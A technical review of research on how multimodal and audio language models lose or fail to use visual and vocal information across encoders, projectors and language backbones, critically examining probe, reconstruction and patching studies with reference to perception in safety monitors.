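Other projectors merge neighbouring patches. *Average pooling* replaces a block of patches with their mean. *Pixel-unshuffle* joins a block's vectors end to end, and an MLP then turns the result into one token, as in Qwen3-VL. The *C-Abstractor* combines neighbours with learned weights.

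The *Q-Former*, from an early multimodal model called BLIP-2, uses a fixed set of learned queries. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026) describes it as 32 queries that interact with hundreds of visual tokens from CLIP. *Resamplers* work on the same principle. For query q_i, the output is a weighted average over all patches j:

y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, with a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √c)

Here k_j and v_j are two linear transformations of patch j's features, c is their length, and the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. If a query puts a weight of 0.9 on the patch with the pistol, most of that patch's information gets through. If it spreads its weight evenly over 576 patches, the pistol contributes less than 0.2% of the result. The number of visual tokens equals the number of queries, however crowded the photograph is. (Speech and video models use similar designs to merge moments in time.)

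### Stretching and averaging

Among the points A (0, 0), B (1, 0) and C (0, 0.5), A's nearest neighbour is C. Stretching the vertical axis tenfold moves C to (0, 5), so B becomes A's nearest neighbour. No information is lost, because dividing the vertical coordinates by ten restores the original points.

Averaging, unlike rearranging, discards information. If a feature has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0 in four patches, its mean is 0.25, the same as if it had the value 0.25 in each. After average pooling, no backbone can recover from this mean whether the feature was strong in one patch or weak in all four. Real patches have many features, and the others may still distinguish the two cases.

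### What *Lost in Embeddings* measured

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each with a different projector:

| Model | Projector | Encoder output | Projector output | Numbers out / in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | MLP | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 400% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merges four patches, then MLP | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 70% |
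| Idefics2 | Resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 40% |

LLaVA's projector has an output large enough to keep all the information it receives. The other two projectors output fewer numbers than they receive, but they may not lose any information if the encoder's features are redundant.

Li and colleagues first measured neighbour overlap, the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same after projection. They averaged each image's patches into one vector and compared the 10, 50 or 100 nearest images. The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and never exceeded 61.6%. The paper's headline figure of 40–60% divergence applies to these two models, but Qwen2.5-VL's projector changed nearly 90% of the neighbours.

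This does not show that the projectors lost information. In the stretching example, the overlap for a single nearest neighbour of A falls to zero without any loss. A retrieval test with photographs of 200 bird species makes the same point with real features. The table shows how often at least one of the five nearest images was of the right species:

| Model | Before projector | After projector |
|---|---|---|
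| LLaVA | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL's projector reordered the most neighbours and more than doubled the success rate. It cannot have added information about the birds, so it must have rearranged the features so that images of the same species were closer together. The other two models' success rates could likewise have fallen because their projectors moved images of the same species farther apart, rather than because they discarded information.

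High overlap would not be reassuring either, because it can hide the loss of a small detail, as CKA can.

### Can a network rebuild the features?

Li and colleagues' second test addresses information loss more directly. They trained a network to rebuild the encoder's features. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average squared error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

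The features were normalised beforehand. If this gave each feature a variance of 1, a network that always produced the average would have an error of about 1. On that scale, the reconstruction network recovered roughly 90% of the variation in LLaVA's features, even though about half the neighbours had changed. LLaVA's MLP therefore seems mostly to rearrange the information.

The Qwen2.5-VL result is doubtful. An error of 1.069 is no better than a network could get by ignoring its input, and the average error was the same to three decimal places on all five datasets. The reconstruction network probably failed to learn, since the bird test shows that the projector's output contains plenty of information.

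The error also depends on the network used to rebuild the features. When Li and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA's features with a transformer instead of an MLP, the error rose from about 0.05 to 0.23 with the same projector. They used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the differences between models may partly reflect this choice. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the projector or the reconstruction network causes the error. LLaVA's low error with the MLP is still evidence that its projector preserves information, but the high errors for the other two models are only weak evidence of loss.

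### Reconstruction errors and wrong answers

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models gave worse answers where reconstruction failed. They used VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. A mask marks the part of each image that contains the answer.

LLaVA tended to be wrong when the error was high in the marked patches, but not when it was high elsewhere. For example, when asked for the fifth number in a picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8", and patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest error. Idefics2 tended to be wrong when the error was high anywhere, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between the error and wrong answers.

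The paper's abstract says that areas of high loss "reliably predict" where models struggle, which is too strong. For image captions, where the paper gives exact figures, the correlation between reconstruction error and caption quality was only about −0.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for Idefics2. Small print may also be hard to reconstruct and hard to read without one causing the other. The contrast between marked and unmarked patches in LLaVA is better evidence, because an image that is difficult overall should raise the error in both. Li and colleagues suggest penalising reconstruction error during training. If that improved the models' answers, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

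### A projector made from summary statistics

If a projector's main job is to rearrange features, it may not need to learn much about individual images. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this by calculating a projector, called PORTAL, without training it on any image-caption pairs:

1. Collect the encoder's features for a set of images, and the backbone's word vectors.
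2. For each of the two sets, find the average and the 512 directions in which the vectors vary most.
3. Map the strongest image direction onto the strongest word direction, the second onto the second, and so on.
4. Stretch or shrink each direction so that the image features vary as much as the word vectors do.

Apart from the rotation in step 3, this is much like the stretching example in 512 dimensions. Gröger and colleagues then gave every model the same further training on 665,000 examples. Across seven encoder-backbone pairs, PORTAL's average score was 96% to 106% of that of a projector first trained on 558,000 captioned images.

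PORTAL ignores the meaning of each direction, so a good starting point apparently only needs to put the features in a range the backbone can process. It also initially drops half of CLIP's 1,024 dimensions, but further training could restore them, so the good scores do not prove that these dimensions are useless.

Reading was sometimes an exception. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone, PORTAL averaged 26.6 on four tests of text and charts, compared with 28.7 for the trained projector. On such tests, PORTAL did better than the trained projector with two of the three smallest backbones and worse with the third.

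### Swapping the projector

The most direct way to compare designs is to change only the projector. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Preserve or To Compress*, did this with a CLIP encoder, a LLaMA 2 backbone and images of 336 by 336 pixels:

| Projector | Visual tokens | Whole image | Details | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 576 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 59.8 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
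| Average pooling | 144 | 74.5 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 68.0 | 54.1 | 57.3 |

Average pooling lowered scores by less than one point on questions about the whole image, such as its scene or style, but by seven points on tasks that depend on details, such as locating objects and reading text. A developer who tests a compressed model only on questions about the whole image could easily miss the larger drop.

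The Q-Former did worst even on whole images, which suggests a training problem as well as a loss of detail. It learned more slowly than the other designs, and Lin and colleagues trained on only 1.23 million examples. They note that InstructBLIP, which also uses a Q-Former, was trained on about 130 million.

Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, compared a resampler with pixel-unshuffle using a newer encoder and backbone, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3. These are the scores on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images:

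| Patches per visual token | Training examples | Resampler | Pixel-unshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 million | 68.7 | 83.6 |
| 16 | 8 million | 78.3 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 16 million | 81.2 | 83.2 |

With 8 million examples, the resampler scored almost 10 points lower when it produced four times as many tokens, so a shortage of tokens cannot explain the drop. Fang and colleagues point out that pixel-unshuffle ties each token to a fixed part of the image, whereas a resampler has to learn any such layout from data.

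*Honeybee* (2023) found a similar weakness on questions about where things are. With 256 visual tokens each, a resampler scored 45.6, a linear layer 52.6 and a C-Abstractor 56.3.

The projector's design matters more when compression is stronger. In *MS-Resampler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens to 36. With a version of pixel-unshuffle, the score for reading text in photographs fell from 58.2 to 48.1, while the score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, fell only from 85.9 to 84.6. Their own projector, which combines resamplers that focus on areas of different sizes, kept the reading score at 55.8.

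A projector that outputs fewer tokens can perform better if it receives more information from the encoder. *Spatial-Aware Efficient Projector for MLLMs via Multi-Layer Feature Aggregation* (2024) reports that two projectors that combined features from several encoder layers beat an MLP on spatial tasks with 75% fewer tokens, while compressing projectors that used a single layer did worse than the MLP. Some of the spatial information the single-layer projectors lacked was therefore available in other encoder layers.

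The projector limits what the model can perceive when a few tokens have to represent a detailed image, or when fixed queries have not learned to preserve location. Both are good reasons to avoid a model with 32 or 64 visual tokens per photograph for a monitor that has to tell a phone from a pistol in a crowd. A projector that keeps one token per patch, or joins small blocks of patches end to end, is much less likely to lose the information needed to identify the pistol.

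### Retraining only the projector

Even a projector that keeps every token can deliver details in a form the backbone cannot use. Lee and colleagues tested this with their 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 model. They froze the encoder and the backbone, and trained only the projector on 1,000 examples of one visual task at a time. These are some of the results on BLINK, in percent:

| Trained task | Score before | Score after | Other 13 tasks before | Other 13 tasks after |
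|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching points between images | 26.2 | 56.4 | 41.8 | 45.5 |
| Judging visual similarity | 57.8 | 84.4 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| Locating objects | 47.5 | 63.1 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| Fitting a missing piece | 50.7 | 56.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |

The encoder did not change, so its features must already have contained the information behind any real gain in perception. The original projector had either discarded that information or passed it on in an unusable form.

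Some of the gain may have nothing to do with perception. Retraining the projector can steer the backbone toward a certain kind of answer, much as an instruction would, which might be why most of the untrained tasks improved a little. On the missing-piece task, the score rose from 42.4% to 81.6% on new puzzles of the kind used in training but by only 6 points on BLINK, so the projector had probably adapted to one style of puzzle. The small gain in counting is also hard to interpret, because the encoder may lack the necessary detail or 1,000 examples may be too few.

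## Does the language model use the visual information that reaches it?

The language model often fails to use the visual information that reaches it, at least in the small open models that researchers can examine. In several experiments, a simple probe could read the correct answer from a model's visual features, while the model did little better than it would have without the image. Some of these results overstate the problem because the probe had an easier task than the model, but enough of them hold up to conclude that many perceptual errors arise after the projector.

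### Worse than their own encoders

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared multimodal models with a direct readout of their encoders. The researchers attached four encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and kept them frozen, so the readout and the language model worked from the same features.

One task shows two photographs of the same scene, taken in different light or from a different position. A dot marks a point in the first photograph, and the model has to say which of four labelled dots in the second marks the same point. The readout needs no training:

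1. Take the encoder's feature vector for the patch under the dot in the first photograph.
2. Take the vectors for the patches under the four dots in the second.
3. Choose the dot whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the first.

These are the results for DINOv2, in percent:

| Task | Encoder readout | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
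| Matching similar parts of objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Finding the image with a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the three point-matching tasks and 50% on distance and art style. On the first task, the gap between encoder and output is 65 points, and the model did worse with the photographs than with a blank image. The models chose each answer letter about as often with the photographs as without them, which suggests that many answers came from the language prior.

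DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it did not score highest on any of them. A developer who ranks encoders by the whole model's scores may therefore be measuring how well the backbone uses each encoder rather than how much visual information the encoder captures.

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap:

- *The features degrade on the way.* They applied the same readout to the projector's output and to each layer of the backbone. Accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it fell on some tasks.
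- *The model misunderstands the question.* They placed up to ten trainable vectors in front of the question and trained them on 1,000 examples, with everything else frozen. The gains were small and levelled off after one to five vectors.
- *The backbone does not use the features.* They fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the backbone separately. Fine-tuning the backbone gave the highest accuracy on most tasks. According to the project page of *Hidden in plain sight*, it also did most to reduce the bias towards certain letters and to increase attention to the image.

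The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the researchers gave the readout the exact position of every dot, while the models had to find the dots and their labels in the picture. *DepthLM*, which trained multimodal models to estimate the distance to a given pixel, identified locating the specified pixel as one of the two main obstacles. Once its training method dealt with both, fairly small models became about as accurate as pure vision models, with no change to their architecture.

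In these models, only the projector was trained on images, so Vicuna also had no chance to adapt. Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were also trained for use in the multimodal model, so the frozen parts cannot fully explain them.

Lee and colleagues made GLM-5.2 much better at matching points by retraining only its projector, so the backbone does not always have to change. Some information that looks unused is therefore better described as inaccessible to that particular backbone.

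### Dog breeds, counting and positions

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at three stages and compared them with the model's written answers. They also trained probes on shuffled labels as a control. The models come from the LLaVA family, and the values are percentages:

| Task | Model | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Backbone-output probe | Answer |
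|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Counting one to four objects | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Relative position | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Relative position | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |

The projector preserved nearly everything the probes could read, and the large drop for dog breeds came in the backbone. One might object that the encoder probe had practised on dog breeds and the model had not. But the probe on the backbone's output had the same practice and still reached only 37.5%. By that stage, the breed had become hard to read. (The researchers averaged the output vectors before probing them, which may have hidden some of it.)

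Chandhok and colleagues attribute this failure to the training data. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds, so training did little to teach the backbone to pass on breed information. A safety monitor could have the same weakness with types of weapon or drug if its training data contain few questions about them.

The encoder's features must have contained information about relative position, although Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder lost it. In their results, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.0% correctly from features on which the probe scored 50.5%, while a text-only model scored only 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The probes missed the information, making the encoder look weak, because they averaged all the patches, which removes much of the information about where things are.

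The diagram study by Yoshida and colleagues offers weaker evidence of unused information. Qwen3-VL-8B could barely identify an arrow's direction or whether a path connected two shapes, and probes beat chance on both. But probe accuracy on relations between shapes was near chance in every encoder layer and changed little in the backbone. For paths, it was only slightly above chance even at the question's text tokens. If a probe is right 55% of the time, a model that made perfect use of the same signal would still be wrong 45% of the time.

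The ablations were also inconclusive. Removing the features for arrow direction had almost no effect, but the model's accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further. On flowcharts, it scored exactly 50% on arrow direction.

### Answers that do not change when the image does

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* measured use of the image by blurring only the part that the question is about. If p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original image and p′(a) the probability with the blurred one, the sensitivity is

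Σ_a p(a) log [p(a) / p′(a)].

A value of 0 means that the blur made no difference. If the blur lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% on a yes-or-no question, the value is about 0.04. The study counted questions with values below 0.05 as insensitive, and these made up 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

It then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive. For each of six models, a probe on the model's own encoder had to tell the blurred images from the originals. The second column of numbers shows how often the blur changed the model's most likely answer:

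| Model | Probe detects the blur | Top answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9% | 10.8% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3% | 8.4% |

The study subtracts the second number from the first and gets a gap of 66 to 71 points, which it attributes to visual information that never reaches the answer. This attribution is too strong, because a probe with no information about the blur would still be right half the time, while an answer that ignores the blur changes 0% of the time. The gap would therefore be 50 points even if the encoder registered nothing about the blur. Qwen3-VL's 2.4% was also nearly guaranteed to be low, because the study selected images on which that model's answers barely changed.

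A bigger problem is that a probe can detect blur even when the information needed to answer the question is missing. For example, it can pick up softened edges around a man's hand without any information about whether he is holding a phone or a pistol.

The unchanged answer may also be correct. A blurred car on a road is still recognisably a car, so a good model should keep answering yes when asked whether there is a car in the picture. Most of the unchanged answers were right. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive. On MMVP, it was wrong on 15.0% of the least sensitive fifth and 25.0% of the most sensitive fifth.

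Some of these cases are still real failures. On HallusionBench, a test built around misleading images, typically 25% to 30% of the least sensitive fifth of answers were wrong and given with above-average confidence. A filter that relies on the model's confidence would let these through. But models do not generally ignore images, since blurring the whole picture left only 6% of Qwen3-VL's answers insensitive.

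### When expectation beats the picture

A more informative test edits the image so that the correct answer changes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with classic visual illusions. A model trained on many statements that the two lines in a famous illusion are equally long may repeat this after one of them is lengthened. Many models kept their original answer after the edit had made it false. This fits a strong language prior, but the test measures only answers, and the paper lists low resolution and tangled visual features among the possible causes.

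Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, 2026) studied ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used 493 images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked about the colour. They used the logit lens to track how the scores of the colour shown ("blue") and the object's usual colour ("yellow") changed across the layers at the answer position. The colour shown typically overtook the usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the backbone. In the seven smaller models, it was still ahead at the end for 58% to 96% of the images.

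Even when the models followed their language prior and ended up favouring "yellow" for a blue banana, the colour information had reached the backbone. The activations for the blue banana differed from those for an ordinary yellow one by about as much as when the models favoured "blue", and probes on early backbone layers decoded the colour about equally well in both groups. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call the error a failure of *arbitration*, meaning the choice between the visual evidence and the prior.

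Their other evidence for this is less convincing. They report that success correlates much more strongly with the final gap between the two words' scores (0.85) than with the strength of the encoding (0.20). But that gap practically is the model's answer, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable.

Copying activations from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run changed 60% to 84% of the answers from "blue" to "yellow". Almost all of the effect came from the visual tokens. This confirms that the visual tokens carry the colour the answer depends on. However, the test mainly covered images the model had answered correctly, so it does not explain why the model sometimes follows its prior instead of the image.

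The colour of a large object is also among the easiest things to perceive, so if a model calls a blue banana yellow, lost detail is an unlikely explanation. If it calls a blurry pistol 13 pixels long a phone, lost detail and the model's expectations are both plausible explanations. They can also combine, because an expectation more easily outweighs a weak visual signal.

### Attention to the right place

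In every layer, a token's *attention weights* set how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used these weights to check which parts of the input models attend to. They used test images in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for the answer. In models from several families, attention went mostly to the text in early layers, then concentrated on the image patches inside the boxes in later layers.

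The model's deeper layers attended to the right part of the picture even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model answered "nano receiver", apparently because that phrase often appears near the brand name Logitech in text.

The researchers conclude from this that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. Attention weights cannot establish that, because they show where information comes from, not what it contains. A model could attend to a man's hand even if the visual features from that region don't identify what he is holding. For many of these errors, the result does rule out the possibility that the model never found the relevant part of the image.

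High attention is not even necessary for a correct answer. Salazar and colleagues, whose patching experiments showed that a model can name an object straight from its visual tokens, found a different route for other questions. To say whether one object was left or right of another, Qwen3-VL-4B first moved the information from the visual tokens into the words of the question, and the answer then came from those words. When the researchers gave the visual tokens and the question words conflicting information, these were the shares of answers that followed the question words:

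| Task | Simple drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relating two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating one object | 0% | 89.9% |

The model used a completely different route to locate objects in photographs than in drawings, perhaps because photographs contain distracting objects. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model began to route even object names through the words of the question.

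Low attention from the final position to the image is weak evidence that a model isn't using the image, because the visual information may already be in the text tokens. When Salazar and colleagues blocked information in the visual tokens from reaching the question words, accuracy on relations in photographs fell by 34.9 points, compared with 1.5 points when they blocked only the direct route from the visual tokens to the final position.

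If a detail doesn't reach the question words, the model may answer a relational question wrongly even though the visual tokens still contain the detail. This is a plausible explanation for weaker models' left-right errors, but the patching experiments included only questions that the model answered correctly.

### Recognition that comes too late

Using an image often takes more than perceiving it. To say which country a glacier is in, a model has to recognise the glacier and then recall a fact about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, measured the second step. They kept only images whose subject the model could name, and compared its answers with those of a language model that got the name in text instead of the image. Of 14 models, 11 recalled fewer facts from the image. These are some of the results on 1,000 questions each, in percent:

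| Model | Given the name | Given the image | Given the image, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 46 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 63 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 |

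Their explanation is that the model identifies what an image shows too late to look up facts about it. When a text contains the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", early layers of the backbone look up facts about the glacier and add them to the representation of the name. Visual tokens start out in a form quite unlike words, and in the LLaVA models they only come to represent the glacier in the middle layers, after the layers that do the lookup.

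Probe results support this. In three LLaVA models, probes could hardly identify the subject of an image in the early layers, but their accuracy rose steeply in the middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or nothing, probe accuracy was high from the first layers.

Venhoff and colleagues also intervened on questions that a LLaVA model got wrong and its text-only counterpart got right. They copied the output of the early lookup layers from the text-only model into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same activations at random positions. Late recognition therefore seems to explain part of the loss, but much of it remains unexplained.

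Step-by-step reasoning probably helps because the model can write the name down. The name then enters the backbone as ordinary words, which the early layers can process. The positive integration gap in *DISSECT*, where models did better from their own descriptions than from the images, may have a similar cause.

The same failure could affect a safety monitor. It may name an extremist symbol when asked what the picture shows, and explain the symbol's meaning when asked in text, yet label the picture harmless when it has to recognize the symbol and recall its meaning in one step.

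### What the backbone adds and loses

So far, the backbone has mostly appeared as the place where information goes to waste. It also improves what it receives. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the *value vectors* of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which hold the content that other tokens receive when they attend to a visual token. They tested how well these vectors could outline objects or match points between images, and compared them with the projector's output and with the original SigLIP encoder from before multimodal training:

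| Task | Projector output | Best in backbone | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from the background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining an object shared by several images | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining objects of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

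The backbone improved on the projector's output in all six tasks, though it stayed below the original encoder in three. The data-processing inequality means the backbone cannot add information about the image, so it must have made existing information easier to read. Object outlines improved over roughly the first half of the layers and then worsened sharply, probably because later layers prepare the text of the answer.

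The backbone's scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best value vectors across all layers and attention heads, and the best of many scores is partly luck. This affects the comparison with SigLIP less. The original SigLIP encoder scored higher than the projector's output on every task, so either multimodal training made the encoder worse at these tasks or the projector made the information harder to read. Part of the loss therefore occurs before the backbone, even in a model whose backbone also fails to use some of the information it receives.

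The order of the input may be another limitation. Images usually come before the question, and each token can only use information from earlier tokens, so the visual tokens are the same for every question. When the researchers put a sentence identifying the type of scene before a photograph of a motorway at night, the score for outlining objects rose from 63.4 to 68.2. A false description lowered it to 62.1.

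Liu, Kamath and colleagues also counted how often the value vectors pointed to the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. In a test of matching art styles, the model was wrong on 46.2% of the questions, and the vectors were right on 72% of those, or 33.3% of all questions. The test has only two options, so random vectors would also be right in half of the model's errors. If the vectors carried the answer in some errors and were right by chance in half of the rest, they carried it in about 44% of the errors, or 20% of all questions.

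When the task was matching parts of similar objects, by contrast, the value vectors gave the right answer and the model a wrong one in only 7.5% of the questions, which is less than random choice among four options would produce. Using these vectors better would hardly have helped. Fu and colleagues found a large gap on a similar task with a different encoder and a weaker model, so the amount of information that goes unused depends heavily on the model as well as the task.

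### Would a larger backbone use more of it?

A larger backbone could in principle recover inaccessible or unused information, but in practice the gains are uneven:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT | 31.0% (7B) | 49.4% (34B) |
| Relative position, LLaVA-1.5 | 63.0% (7B) | 74.0% (13B) |
| Counting, LLaVA-1.5 | 81.0% (7B) | 73.8% (13B) |
| Unusual colours, InternVL2 | 58% (8B) | 87% (26B) |
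| Unusual colours, Qwen2-VL | 75% (7B) | 96% (72B) |
| Unusual colours, LLaVA-1.5 | 91% (7B) | 91% (13B) |

The first three rows come from Chandhok and colleagues and the last three from Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who counted how often the visible colour outscored the usual one. The larger versions may also differ in their training or encoders, so size may not account for all of the improvement.

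The improvement on unusual colours is the best evidence that larger models follow the image more when it conflicts with the language prior. It counts against the suggestion in *KidVis* that more powerful backbones give plausible answers instead of visible ones. But on dog breeds, a 42-point gap remained between the encoder probe and the answer with the larger backbone, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B was no more sensitive to blurring than the 7B version.

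Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, scored 12 points lower on recall from images than from names, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 2 points lower. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL did better because its multimodal training used more than 4 trillion tokens. Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped without making the model larger, and the much smaller models in *DepthLM* were more than twice as accurate at estimating distance as most advanced multimodal models. A developer whose monitor misses a detail that a probe can detect should therefore try training on that detail before paying for a larger backbone.

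Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much of it from the LLaVA family, which had little training on images by current standards. The largest gaps probably do not carry over to frontier models. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL already recognise the subject of an image early enough to use the backbone's stored facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only 3 or 4 points when given an image instead of a name, and lost nothing with step-by-step reasoning. Current frontier models routinely reason before they answer, so late recognition is probably a minor problem for them when they can put the detail into words.

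The language prior is harder to dismiss as an explanation. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of "cirto" as "grito" looks like the same kind of error as calling a blue banana yellow. Reasoning would not help if the model had already written down the wrong word. But outsiders cannot check whether the correct letters reached the model's backbone.

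## Where do audio models lose tone of voice and other sounds?

Most audio models carry information about tone of voice well into the language backbone, but many of them answer as if they had only a transcript. Models also often don't mention other sounds, such as a siren behind a conversation, unless the user asks.

Delivery matters for safety because the same words can be a joke, a threat or a plea for help. Someone who tells an emergency operator "I'm fine" in a trembling voice may be in danger, but a monitor that relies on the words alone has no basis for raising an alarm.

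### Why transcription favours words

Many audio encoders are based on the speech recogniser Whisper. Its input is a spectrogram, which records the energy in 80 frequency bands over time (*Application of Whisper in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Whisper cuts or pads each recording to 30 seconds. Its encoder then turns this into 1,500 feature vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds (*Whilter*, 2025).

Models often merge these vectors before the backbone receives them. The model in *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) keeps 25 vectors for ten seconds of sound, so each one covers 0.4 seconds, and a crack in someone's voice can be much shorter.

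Whisper learned by predicting transcripts. For a transcript with words w_1 to w_T, the loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), audio).

A recording of someone whispering "let me in" has the same transcript as a recording of someone screaming it, so training on transcripts does not reward the encoder for telling them apart. Similarly, contrastive pretraining does not reward an image encoder for representing a pistol that the caption leaves out.

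An encoder trained for transcription may still keep differences in tone of voice and other sounds, because how something sounds can help identify the words. Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper's features vary strongly with background noise, even though its transcripts are robust to it. A small classifier on top of the frozen encoder could name the sounds.

### The same sentences in seven styles

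Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, traced speaking style through four models: Whisper-large-v2, Qwen2-Audio-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Chroma-4B. In their recordings, four speakers said the same sentences in seven styles, so the words did not reveal the style. They trained probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth.

In Whisper, probe accuracy rose from about 50% in the first encoder layer to 83% near the end. The other three models also answer questions, so the researchers asked them to describe the tone of each recording. These are the results in percent:

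| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Probe on projector output | 78.5 | 81.3 | – |
| Probe at start of backbone | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Probe in middle of backbone | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Probe on last layer | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Model's own answer | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

The projector removed little of the information that the probes could detect. In Qwen2-Audio, probes detected style almost as well at the last layer as at the projector, yet the model rarely named it. This looks like a clear case of a model retaining information without using it.

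Chroma is harder to interpret. Some style information must have reached its language model in a form that the earlier probe missed. Koduru and colleagues conclude that none did, because the features there are nearly identical for all styles when compared by kernel alignment. But Whisper's features were also nearly identical by that measure, and a probe still read the style from them. Koduru and colleagues also suggest that a later part of Chroma reconstructs the style from context, but this cannot explain the recovery to 80%, since the sentences are the same in every style.

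Accuracy varied enormously between styles:

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 |
| Laughing | 17.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 |
| Happy | 13.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| Sad | 3.8 | 30.4 | 1.7 |
| Confused | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Default | 54.2 | 66.6 | 28.6 |
| Enunciated | 46.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

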